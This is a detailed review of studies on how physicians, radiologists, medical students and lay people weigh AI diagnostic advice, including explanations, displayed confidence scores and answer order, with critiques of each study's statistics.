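Participants count as "deferential" in the main statistical comparison if they never gave a correct final answer when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for age, years of experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who described themselves as more knowledgeable about skin disease (p = 0.005).

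A person can receive this label without deferring to the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of misdiagnosing every image that came with wrong advice, and so of counting as deferential. People who know less are more likely to receive the label for the same reason. If, hypothetically, students could name 8.5% of the diseases unaided and physicians 11.5%, and each person was given two or three wrong predictions, about 80% of the students and 74% of the physicians would count as deferential even if nobody looked at the advice. That gap is about as large as the one the researchers found, and their model did not adjust for accuracy without AI.

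The same objection applies to another of the study's findings, that the most deferential participants were the weakest before they had AI help. Among lay people, the deferential group began at 65.8% and the rest at 72.5%. Some of this difference follows from the definition, but here the label also captures real deference, because the deferential group followed right advice more closely as well as wrong advice. The deferential lay people ended at about 75%, or nine correct answers out of 12. By definition they got none of the wrong-advice images right, so all nine came from the ten images where the AI was right. The other lay people did about as well overall but got at least one wrong-advice image right, so they must have answered about eight or fewer of the ten right-advice images correctly.

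Columbia DBMI overstates the data when it says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". In the model that combined students and physicians, people with 10 to 20 years' experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years. Those with five to ten years, or with more than 20, did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group. The most experienced group was probably small, so its estimate is weak evidence either way. Students and physicians did the same task, and the difference between them was in the direction the checking hypothesis predicts, but the measure cannot distinguish checking an answer from knowing it.

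A better test would give both groups a task on which each starts out accurate enough to have room to get worse, and count how often people who began with the right answer abandoned it. The aneurysm study did something close to this, and its very experienced readers held firm while inexperienced ones did not. Although it had only nine readers, it is stronger evidence than the skin study that expertise has a protective effect.

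### Seeing the AI's answer first

People who see the AI's answer before thinking about the case may anchor on it, keeping their own judgment close to that answer. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and call their results "clear evidence" for this approach.

Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's advice made no detectable difference to their final accuracy. Lay people who answered first ended 0.5 points higher than those who saw the AI first (p = 0.650), and physicians who answered first ended 2.0 points lower (p = 0.572). Those who saw the AI first were more accurate on their first attempt, which they made with its advice, and they hardly changed their answers after the advice disappeared.

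The evidence for anchoring comes from the share of deferential participants. This share is better suited to comparing the two orders than to comparing physicians with students, because the researchers assigned the order at random, so people who knew less should have been about equally common in both groups. Among lay people, seeing the AI first raised the share by 7 to 10 points with each display. None of the four increases was significant alone (p values from 0.067 to 0.170). But they come from separate groups of people, and pooling them roughly gives an increase of about 9 points, which chance would rarely produce.

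The pattern was less consistent among physicians. When the AI gave only a prediction, showing it first made no difference to the share of deferential participants. With written explanations, the share was 19.0 percentage points higher when the AI came first, or 12.1 points after adjusting for other characteristics (p = 0.150). Pooling the four displays gives an increase of about 8 points (p ≈ 0.07). Columbia DBMI's statement that clinicians became "noticeably more likely" to defer is plausible, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

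Greater deference did not lower accuracy, probably because the AI was right on about four images out of five. With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour would do more harm. An order that encourages independent thought also has benefits that a 12-image experiment cannot measure, such as a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's advice.

### Dermatologists given dermatologists' reasons

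Primary care physicians know more about skin disease than the public but less than dermatologists. Two studies of dermatologists tested explanations that resembled the way specialists justify a diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) describes a system that distinguished melanomas from moles and supported each answer with text and marked regions of the image. Its explanations closely matched those that dermatologists gave. Unlike GPT-4V's bullet points, a marked region shows a specialist where to look to check whether the feature is there.

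Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, with these explanations than with a conventional AI that gave only its answer. Xu and colleagues cite the study as consistent with their own finding that the type of explanation made no significant difference to final accuracy. One would expect greater trust without a clear gain in accuracy if explanations reassured people, in this case specialists.

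A follow-up by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find that explanations improved accuracy. It combined a webcam study with one that used dedicated eye-tracking equipment, with 76 dermatologists in total. Their balanced accuracy averaged 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations as well (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

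The gain of 2.8 points is about the same as radiologists got from arrows on chest X-rays. The dermatologists' average mixes right and wrong AI predictions, so the gain could come from catching more errors, accepting more right advice or both. Neither dermatologist study included lay people, so they cannot show whether the same marked regions and reasons would have misled beginners. They do suggest that the poor results of written explanations among Xu's physicians may not apply to every expert or every kind of written reason. A dermatologist who reads that a border is irregular, and sees which part the AI marked, can disagree with that specific claim.

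## Written reasoning from language models, given to radiologists and medical students

The dermatologists in Chanda's study could check each reason against a marked region of the image. A language model such as GPT-4 usually gives only written reasons, and two experiments on how these affect readers led to opposite conclusions. Researchers concluded from an experiment with American radiologists that step-by-step reasoning helped doctors find the model's mistakes, but in an experiment with Chinese medical students, written reasons made the students more likely to accept the mistakes.

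### Radiologists with advice from GPT-4

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing the diagnosis instead of picking it from a list. The cases came from a public quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

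The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI. The second saw a short answer with a single diagnosis, the third saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and the fourth saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, often called a chain of thought.

| | GPT-4 right, out of 20 cases | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
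|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 | +5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 13 | +2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | +12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The researchers reported ranges because they counted cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct separately from those where it was not. Only the group with step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the group without AI (p = 0.001). It also scored 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points higher than the ranked-list group (p = 0.004).

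Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians "to identify and correct potential errors" in the model's predictions. Their figures support this only when reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses, and those who saw the short answer rejected 69% to 75%. The reasoning group did better because it accepted more of the correct advice and GPT-4 gave it slightly more correct advice.

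Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. The reasoning group rejected wrong advice in more than two thirds of cases, but can have reached the correct diagnosis in at most about a third of the cases with wrong advice. GPT-4 alone outperformed all the groups of radiologists, so the reasoning group must have scored below 80%, and at least 72 points of that score came from following correct advice.

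The ranked list did the most harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering anything else. In one of their examples, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a melanoma of that eye that had spread. The short answer and the step-by-step reasoning both mentioned melanoma, but the list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma among its five diagnoses. They also suggest that lists may suit more accurate models, which seems reasonable, since a list misleads mainly when the right answer is missing or low down.

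### Better reasoning or better advice

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations. Out of 20 cases, it got one more right than when it gave a short answer, and three more than when it gave a ranked list and only its first choice counted. If radiologists get about 90% of cases right when the advice is right and about 30% when it is wrong, one more right answer from GPT-4 would raise their accuracy by about 3 points. The reasoning itself would then account for roughly 4 of the 7.2 points.

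Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning group still outperformed the short-answer group (p = 0.016). They also analyzed only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Their reported percentages imply that eight cases remained, mostly easy ones, since radiologists without AI got 77.6% of them right. Accuracy was 89.6% with the short answer, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list, and reasoning had no significant advantage. Eight mostly easy cases are too few to settle the question, and they leave out the cases where the formats gave different advice, which could have produced the overall gain.

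The effect of adjusting for the radiologists' backgrounds is unclear. After adjustment for experience, specialist expertise and computer skills, the paper reports a 7.0-point advantage for reasoning over the short answer, which is no longer significant (p = 0.081). However, it gives the same figures for a comparison with the group that had no AI. If those figures actually describe the short answer's gain over no AI, the adjusted advantage of reasoning would be about 8 points and would not have weakened.

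The "short answer" averaged 63 words and sometimes mentioned the findings, while the step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words, so the experiment mostly compared brief justification with longer justification.

The study had no novice group, and its closest test of expertise was a comparison of general and specialised radiologists. The 57 who described themselves as general radiologists did better with reasoning than with the ranked list (p = 0.011), and their advantage over the short answer was of borderline significance (p = 0.0504). The analysis of the 66 with a subspecialty included only cases in their own field. Reasoning raised these specialists' accuracy by 13.0 points over no AI, compared with 7.9 for the short answer.

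Reasoning seems to have helped both groups, but comparing them gives little evidence about whether specialists check it better. The two groups add up to 123 people, so at least 22 radiologists were in both, and the groups were assessed on different cases. The paper does not report how often each group rejected wrong advice.

### Medical students choosing a drug

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. For each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs to show which they thought was the right prescription, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The researchers paid students more for putting more points on the right drug, and also gave money to patients with ALS, a nerve disease, based on the students'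 performance. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, while the students averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions at the start.

Half the students saw only the advice, and the other half also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. In this study, accuracy is the share of points a student finally put on the right drug.

| | Advice only | Advice with reasons | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
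| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The abstract of an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives the changes as 4.3 and 4.6 points, but its results table has the same percentages as the later version. With advice that was right 73% of the time, the reasons raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. If the two effects stayed the same with other models, the reasons would lower accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 44% of the time.

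The students committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. When a student had initially favoured the right drug and the AI then recommended a wrong one, the student's points on the right drug fell from about 80 to 36 without reasons, and to 21 with them. Adding reasons therefore lowered the points by a further 15, about a third of the drop caused by the recommendation alone. Xu and colleagues recommend answering first as a safeguard, but it did not prevent either drop.

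### Why the reasons persuaded

Khanna and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people revise their beliefs. Suppose a student gives the drug the AI recommends a 30% chance before seeing the advice. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other drugs, the student should raise that to about 82% under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. In the model, an explanation adds weight to the recommendation. If it doubles the weight, the student ends up at 90%.

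The student gains 8 points of accuracy when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, the points left for the other four drugs, including the right one, shrink from 18 to 10. The student has no way of knowing whether the AI's persuasion is helping or hurting. Khanna and colleagues argue that language models give equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers because they write from what they have been shown about the patient, without knowing the correct answer. People, by contrast, often show that they may be wrong by hesitating or hedging.

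The students' behaviour fits this account fairly well. From each student's points before and after the advice, the researchers calculated how accurate the student must have believed the AI to be. Reasons raised this figure by similar amounts when the AI was right (from 83.9% to 88.2%) and when it was wrong (from 75.8% to 79.2%). When the advice was right, students treated the AI with reasons as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was, a result the paper emphasises, but most of that excess trust, 10.9 points, was there without reasons.

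The weakest part of the account is the assumption that good and bad advice come with equally good reasons. Some wrong recommendations must rest on a misreading of the case that a knowledgeable reader could spot from the reasons given. The similar increases in trust suggest that the students rarely spotted such errors, but they do not show that a specialist would have missed them.

Some students saw the AI's top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other. Khanna and colleagues expected the probabilities to make students more cautious, but report that they made the AI's reasons more harmful. When the AI was wrong, adding reasons lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities and by 3.1 points without them. The difference is about as large as its margin of error, so it may be chance. Students who saw probabilities were also more accurate before reasons were added.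 With wrong advice and reasons, they kept 11.6% of their points on the right drug, compared with 7.3% for students who saw a single recommendation. The probabilities still seem to have protected students a little, though the reasons reduced that protection.

### The most accurate students

In the earlier draft, Khanna and colleagues also divided the students into quarters by how accurate they were before seeing the advice.

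| Points on the right drug when the AI was wrong | Advice only | Advice with reasons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate quarter | 9.2% | 6.6% | −2.6 |
| Second quarter | 11.5% | 6.9% | −4.6 |
| Third quarter | 13.3% | 8.1% | −5.2 |
| Most accurate quarter | 25.5% | 15.5% | −10.0 |

The draft concludes that explanations systematically harm the most competent. The best students did lose the most points when given reasons, but they also had the most to lose. The top quarter lost 39% of the points they would otherwise have kept, about the same as the two middle quarters and somewhat more than the bottom quarter's 28%. This is roughly what we would expect if reasons were equally persuasive to everyone. The best students resisted wrong advice better than the rest, with or without reasons, but their knowledge does not seem to have made them less susceptible to the reasons.

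The draft also reports that explanations caused the top quarter a net loss of 2.0 points across right and wrong advice, but its own formula and figures give a gain of about 0.4 points. When the AI was wrong, "humble experts", students with above-average accuracy and below-average confidence, did 12.4 points worse with reasons than without them. These were still students, and in the researchers' regression, the effect of reasons when the AI was wrong did not differ significantly between more and less competent students.

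A smaller trial with less advanced participants, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), gave 111 novice medical students correct explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant gain. After a misleading explanation, the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. With only 111 students, though, the trial doesn't rule out a benefit from correct explanations as large as the 6.3 points in Wuhan.

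A correct explanation can still mislead. In a study reported in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, some with written or visual explanations and some with none. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was correct, readers were more likely to agree with the diagnosis. For example, an accurate description of a shadow on the lung may make a reader trust a mistaken conclusion about its cause. When the AI's diagnosis was right but its explanation contained many errors, the explanation lowered readers' performance.

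### Hospital clinicians and deliberately biased models

Before these trials of written reasoning, the best-known evidence on doctors and bad AI advice came from research on image explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) surveyed doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital inpatients in 13 American states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received explanations and 231 did not. Each clinician reviewed about nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases were shown without AI to set a baseline.

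Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from a model the researchers deliberately biased. With the standard model and explanations, accuracy was 4.4 points above the baseline. With the biased model, accuracy fell to 61.7%, 11.3 points below the baseline, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). When the biased model also showed which parts of the image it had used, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline. The researchers concluded that these explanations did not make up for the bias.

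These explanations contained useful evidence. One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its explanations highlighted body fat, which should have made a clinician suspicious. Jabbour told Michigan Engineering that clinicians have to understand the explanation and what it means. Someone who sees highlighted soft tissue may think the highlight is just imprecise and not realise that the model is diagnosing heart failure from the patient's weight.

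Image explanations did little for another group of specialists, though their AI was not deliberately biased. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant.

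### Why the conclusions differ

| | Spitzer and colleagues | Khanna and colleagues | Jabbour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Practising radiologists | Senior medical students | Practising hospital clinicians |
| Wrong advice | The model's own errors | The model's own errors | Errors from deliberate bias |
| Explanation | Step-by-step reasoning | A paragraph of reasoning | Highlighted parts of an image |
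| Effect on wrong advice, compared with no explanation or a short one | None apparent | Made it more harmful | Little or none |

The two studies of written reasoning mostly agree about correct advice, which both radiologists and students followed more often when it came with reasons. The studies differ on wrong advice, but less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Reasoning clearly made the students accept more errors, while Spitzer's radiologists accepted about as many with reasoning as with a short answer.

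Expertise could explain this. A radiologist can check each step of an argument against the scan, whereas a student who does not know the guidelines for a drug can only judge whether the argument sounds right. The skin study by Xu and colleagues weakly supports this explanation, since written explanations swayed lay people more than primary care physicians. But in the Wuhan experiment, where everyone did the same task, the more accurate students were as easily swayed by the reasons as most of the others.

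The tasks might explain the difference just as well. Spitzer's radiologists had to think of a diagnosis and type it, while Khanna's students moved points between five drugs, one of which the AI had just recommended. The students could show even a slight change of mind by moving a few points, but a typed diagnosis changes only when the reader replaces one answer with another. The difference could also be due to chance. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning was wrong on only four cases, so the 30% figure is based on 92 readings by 23 radiologists, and the short answers were wrong on a slightly different number of cases. A modest increase in overreliance could easily have gone undetected.

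The results from Jabbour's clinicians are harder to reconcile with the checking hypothesis, because they were practising doctors who received bad advice with an explanation that pointed to the flaw. However, that explanation was only a highlighted area, with no words. A sentence stating that the model had diagnosed heart failure because the patient was overweight would have been much easier to reject, but a language model asked to justify the same diagnosis would probably have written about fluid in the lungs.

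## How specialists weigh the model's displayed confidence

A specialist can use a confidence score more precisely than a paragraph of reasons, although the score contains no argument to check. Someone who already has a rough probability in mind can calculate how far the AI's probability should move it, and researchers can compare that result with how much people actually adjust their estimates.

### Combining two probabilities

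Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, and a model then puts it at 80%. The two estimates are easiest to combine as odds, the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that they don't. A probability of 30% gives odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, and 80% gives odds of 80 to 20, or 4. If the chance of pneumonia was 50% before anyone looked at the image, the combined odds are 0.43 × 4 = 1.71, a probability of about 63%.

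That calculation started from even odds. For any other starting point, or prior odds, the formula is:

combined odds = radiologist's odds × model's odds ÷ prior odds

If only one patient in ten has pneumonia, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same two estimates combine to about 94%. The result is higher than either estimate because the radiologist's 30% and the model's probability are both above the usual 10% rate, so each is evidence for pneumonia. A reader should therefore compare the model's probability with how common the disease is among similar patients, not with 50%.

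Both answers assume that the two estimates are independent, meaning that among patients with pneumonia, a high estimate from the radiologist doesn't make a high estimate from the model any more likely, and the same holds among patients without it. That is seldom true when both estimates come from the same X-ray. Suppose the prior odds are even again, and both estimates reflect a shadow that doubles the odds of pneumonia by itself. Multiplying the odds from the two estimates counts the shadow twice. Dividing by two corrects this and gives odds of 0.86, or a probability of 46%, so pneumonia is now less likely than not. If the shared feature instead halved the odds, the correction would raise the probability to 77%. And if the radiologist had already correctly weighed everything the model used, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%.

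Radiologists usually can't tell how much evidence they share with a model. A record of past cases would resolve this by showing how many patients had pneumonia when the radiologist estimated about 30% and the model about 80%. Without a record, they can still ask whether the model's number probably reflects something they missed or a feature they have already considered. If the model reads only the image, the patient's cough and fever are mostly separate evidence.

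### What radiologists did with the AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how close radiologists come to this standard. They first released the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2023, and the figures here come from the August 2026 version.

The 227 radiologists in the experiment judged chest X-rays of past patients. For each possible finding, they used a slider to estimate its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They saw some X-rays alone, and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The main results cover two broad findings (areas of the lung that look opaque and abnormalities around the heart). Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the average judgment of five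 experienced chest specialists.

By that measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists' estimates also contained information that the AI's lacked, since the best possible combination of the two would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

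The average combines two opposite effects. The AI improved radiologists' estimates when it was nearly certain that a finding was absent and worsened them when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. The results for radiologists' own confidence may be less reliable, because Agarwal and colleagues sorted readings by the unaided estimate and measured the change from that same estimate. A confident estimate that was right partly by luck would tend to look worse on a second reading even without AI.

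To find out why the AI's information did not help more, Agarwal and colleagues added two weights to the formula:

combined odds = (radiologist's odds)^*d* × (model's odds ÷ prior odds)^*b*

The radiologists' behaviour fitted a weight of 0.88 on their own estimate and 0.26 on the AI's, where someone who used both sources fully would have weights of 1. In the pneumonia example with even prior odds, these weights would move the radiologist from 30% to only about 40%. The low weight on the AI is surprising, because the radiologists had seen evidence of the AI's performance and its predictions for 50 example patients.

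Underweighting the AI wastes information but does no harm by itself, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the evidence that the radiologist and the AI share can move the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds, and so estimates 43%. The model's estimate reflects the same shadow and also a texture that halves the odds, which brings it to 27%. The texture is the only new information, so the radiologist should come down to 27%. But 27% is above the usual rate of 20%, so a radiologist who treats the model's estimate as independent will count it as further evidence for the finding. They would go up to 53% if they gave the AI full weight, and to 46% with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

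When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although using the information correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what would happen to a radiologist who gave the AI full weight but ignored the overlap between its information and their own.

| Ignoring the overlap would move the radiologist | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI, on a 100-point scale |
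|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| In the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

The large gain in a quarter of the readings almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the rest. A model in which the radiologists ignored the overlap also fitted their behaviour much better than two models in which they allowed for it. These estimates come from the 68 radiologists who judged the same patients with and without AI. Individuals varied a good deal, and 48% of the radiologists in the whole experiment improved with AI.

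This result limits how much we can expect from the checking hypothesis. Radiologists are trained to judge a shadow, but a bare probability does not show whether the AI based its estimate on that shadow or on something else. They could know the field very well and still not know whether the number contains new information.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either the AI or the radiologist should usually decide a case alone. They would leave cases to the AI when its confidence is high and give many of the uncertain ones to a radiologist who does not see the AI's score. This policy depends on radiologists' habits staying the same, and the experiment was not designed to test whether longer practice would change them.

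Some evidence from hospitals suggests that specialists come to follow AI more over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The tool gives a flag and no probability, so the study doesn't measure how radiologists weigh a score. The radiologists may have agreed more because they had learned when the tool was right or because they were checking it less.

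### Experience did not predict who gained

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for characteristics that predicted which radiologists benefited from the AI. They used 140 of the radiologists from the same experiment and all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. Depending on the radiologist, the AI's effect ranged from raising average error by 1.3 points to lowering it by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale.

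Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, a subspecialty in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who gained, either separately or together. When they used all three to divide the radiologists into those likely to gain more and those likely to gain less, the two groups gained 0.07 and 0.09 points. Each figure had a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Even so, any effect of experience must be much smaller than the differences between individuals.

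Skill at the task did not reliably predict gains either. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between weaker skill and greater improvement when they measured both on the same patients, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used different patients. Using the same cases makes weak readers appear to benefit most, because a radiologist who happens to judge a case badly without AI will probably do better the next time, with or without help.

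The accuracy of the AI's probability mattered much more. A probability within 20 points of the chest specialists' judgment reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. One that was more than 80 points off increased their error by 16.8 points, though such cases were very rare. Probabilities that were too high harmed accuracy more than those that were too low by the same amount.

These findings are compatible with the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best. Yu and colleagues compared the net gain from AI, which combines the benefit of good predictions with the harm of bad ones. Experienced radiologists could catch more errors but also reject more good advice, and so end up with the same net gain as their juniors. All 140 participants in Yu's study were practising radiologists, so it provides little evidence about people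 without training.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and measured how well they knew their own limits, using the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy when working without AI. Radiologists with smaller gaps gained more from AI than others of similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar gaps.

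It makes sense that radiologists who know their own accuracy better would gain more, because the formula gives the right answer only if a radiologist's "30%" comes true about 30% of the time. But the differences were small. Radiologists whose gap between confidence and accuracy was one standard deviation smaller gained an extra 0.5 percentage points in accuracy. The relationship was not significant in several of Martin's checks, including one on a group of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu's. It is also a correlation, so it does not show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make them better at using AI.

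### Which numbers helped with skin lesions

How an AI displays its confidence may matter as much as who is reading it. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested three AI displays with 302 people from 41 countries. Just over half were qualified dermatologists, and most of the rest were dermatology trainees or general practitioners. They assigned close-up images of skin lesions to one of seven diagnoses, first alone and then with the AI's help.

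With a display that gave the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, readers' average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, almost the same as the AI's own average across those diagnoses (77.7%).

A single score for the chance that the lesion was malignant did not help readers, and it suited the task poorly because a lesion with an 84% chance of being malignant could still be any of three diagnoses. Showing similar images with known diagnoses did not help either. Readers spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the class probabilities, and opened fewer of the images as the test went on. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, the similar photographs all had the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, whereas Tschandl's readers saw the closest matches for every diagnosis and had to weigh them up themselves.

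Readers were more likely to give up their first diagnosis when the AI gave a much higher probability to another one. When they kept their own answer over the AI's, it was usually one that the AI had ranked second or third.

Less experienced readers gained more, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.18, so experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation in gains. The least experienced readers changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases and the experts in 14.7%.

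In Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, experts' gain from the AI depended on whether they were sure of their first answer. Seeing the class probabilities raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when they were unsure and changed it by −0.7 points, well within chance, when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI, which is reasonable if their confidence is usually justified, as it was in this experiment. Confident experts also had little room to improve. The experiment inferred confidence from how quickly readers answered, rather than asking them, so some "confident" answers may have been to easy cases.

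The least experienced readers tended to accept the AI's diagnosis even when they had answered quickly. The lay people solving visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* behaved more like the experts, with odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer about 42% lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. But they solved only 37% of the puzzles alone, so their confidence was a much less reliable reason to refuse advice than an expert's.

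Tschandl and colleagues then tested a faulty AI on 155 readers. On some images, they altered the class probabilities so that a wrong diagnosis, chosen at random, had the highest probability. The median reader gained 9.5 points with the normal AI but lost 6.3 points with the altered probabilities. Readers at every level of experience, including experts, were susceptible.

This experiment shows that a confident but wrong prediction can mislead experts. It gives only a rough idea of whether such predictions mislead experts less than they mislead beginners, because only 14 of the readers had more than ten years' experience and each set of images contained just two with altered probabilities.

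### The same numbers for experts and novices

Later studies also find that less skilled readers gain more from AI help with skin lesions. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of ten studies and found the largest gains among clinicians who were not dermatologists. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) describes an experiment in which 41 users of an online training platform saw class probabilities from a newer model. Accuracy rose by 17% for the least competent readers, 12% for the middle group and 6% for the most competent.

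The researchers ranked these readers by their scores on introductory exercises, which avoids the false pattern that Yu and colleagues warn about. But their experiment did not separate right advice from wrong advice, and the weakest readers had the most to gain from any accurate model. The result would therefore look much the same whether the beginners weighed the probabilities sensibly or copied the top diagnosis.

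Two other recent experiments came closer to comparing how much people trust a wrong percentage. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues showed radiology residents a percentage from the AI, and Rainey and colleagues did the same with radiographers. In both studies, wrong advice seemed to harm the less trained group more.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the displayed number. Dusunceli Atman's residents never saw the reports without a risk estimate, and Rainey's participants received the AI's answer and its confidence score together, so a student who followed a wrong answer marked 99% might have followed it without the percentage.

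Randomly varying the score solves this problem. The Johns Hopkins experiment with chest X-rays did this but included too few wrong diagnoses to measure how the score affected the errors each group caught. Khanna and colleagues compared recommendations with and without probabilities, but only among medical students. To test the checking hypothesis properly, researchers would need to give experts and novices the same right and wrong advice, and show high scores to some people and low scores to others.

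Outside medicine, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that among competitive quiz players working with AI, the calibration gap was 8% for high-skill players and 22% for low-skill players (smaller is better). Skilled players may therefore be better at judging when to use an AI, though the study compares more and less skilled enthusiasts, not specialists and the public.

A set of probabilities may add very little for people without special training. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* also tested 80 people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw the AI's probability for every option scored 47.0%, about the same as those who saw only its answer (48.5%). People who read a written explanation from ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%. They followed more of the AI's right answers and also corrected 47.5% of its errors,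 compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. Each group had only 20 people, but the gap in accuracy was unlikely to be due to chance. An LSAT question contains all the facts needed to test an argument about it, so a careful reader can find flaws in a written explanation without knowing any law, while a probability includes no argument to test.

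## How hospital radiologists questioned tools that gave no reasons

Doctors in an experiment see AI advice on a handful of cases and have to respond to it, whereas doctors in a hospital may see it on every case for years and are free to ignore it. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) watched radiologists at work in a hospital. The radiologists' AI tools gave answers without reasons, so they could check an answer only against their own knowledge and the patient's images.

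The researchers studied a teaching hospital they call Urbanside, in a large American city. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing 40 radiologists in chest, breast and children's imaging. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists also teach, so they often explained their reasoning aloud to students while they worked.

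| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool displayed | A circle around each suspected nodule (a small lump) | A star, triangle or plus sign on each suspicious spot | An age in years and months, marked "normal" or "abnormal" |
| What the radiologist could check it against | A CT scan in thin slices, earlier scans | Mammograms from two angles, earlier mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images |
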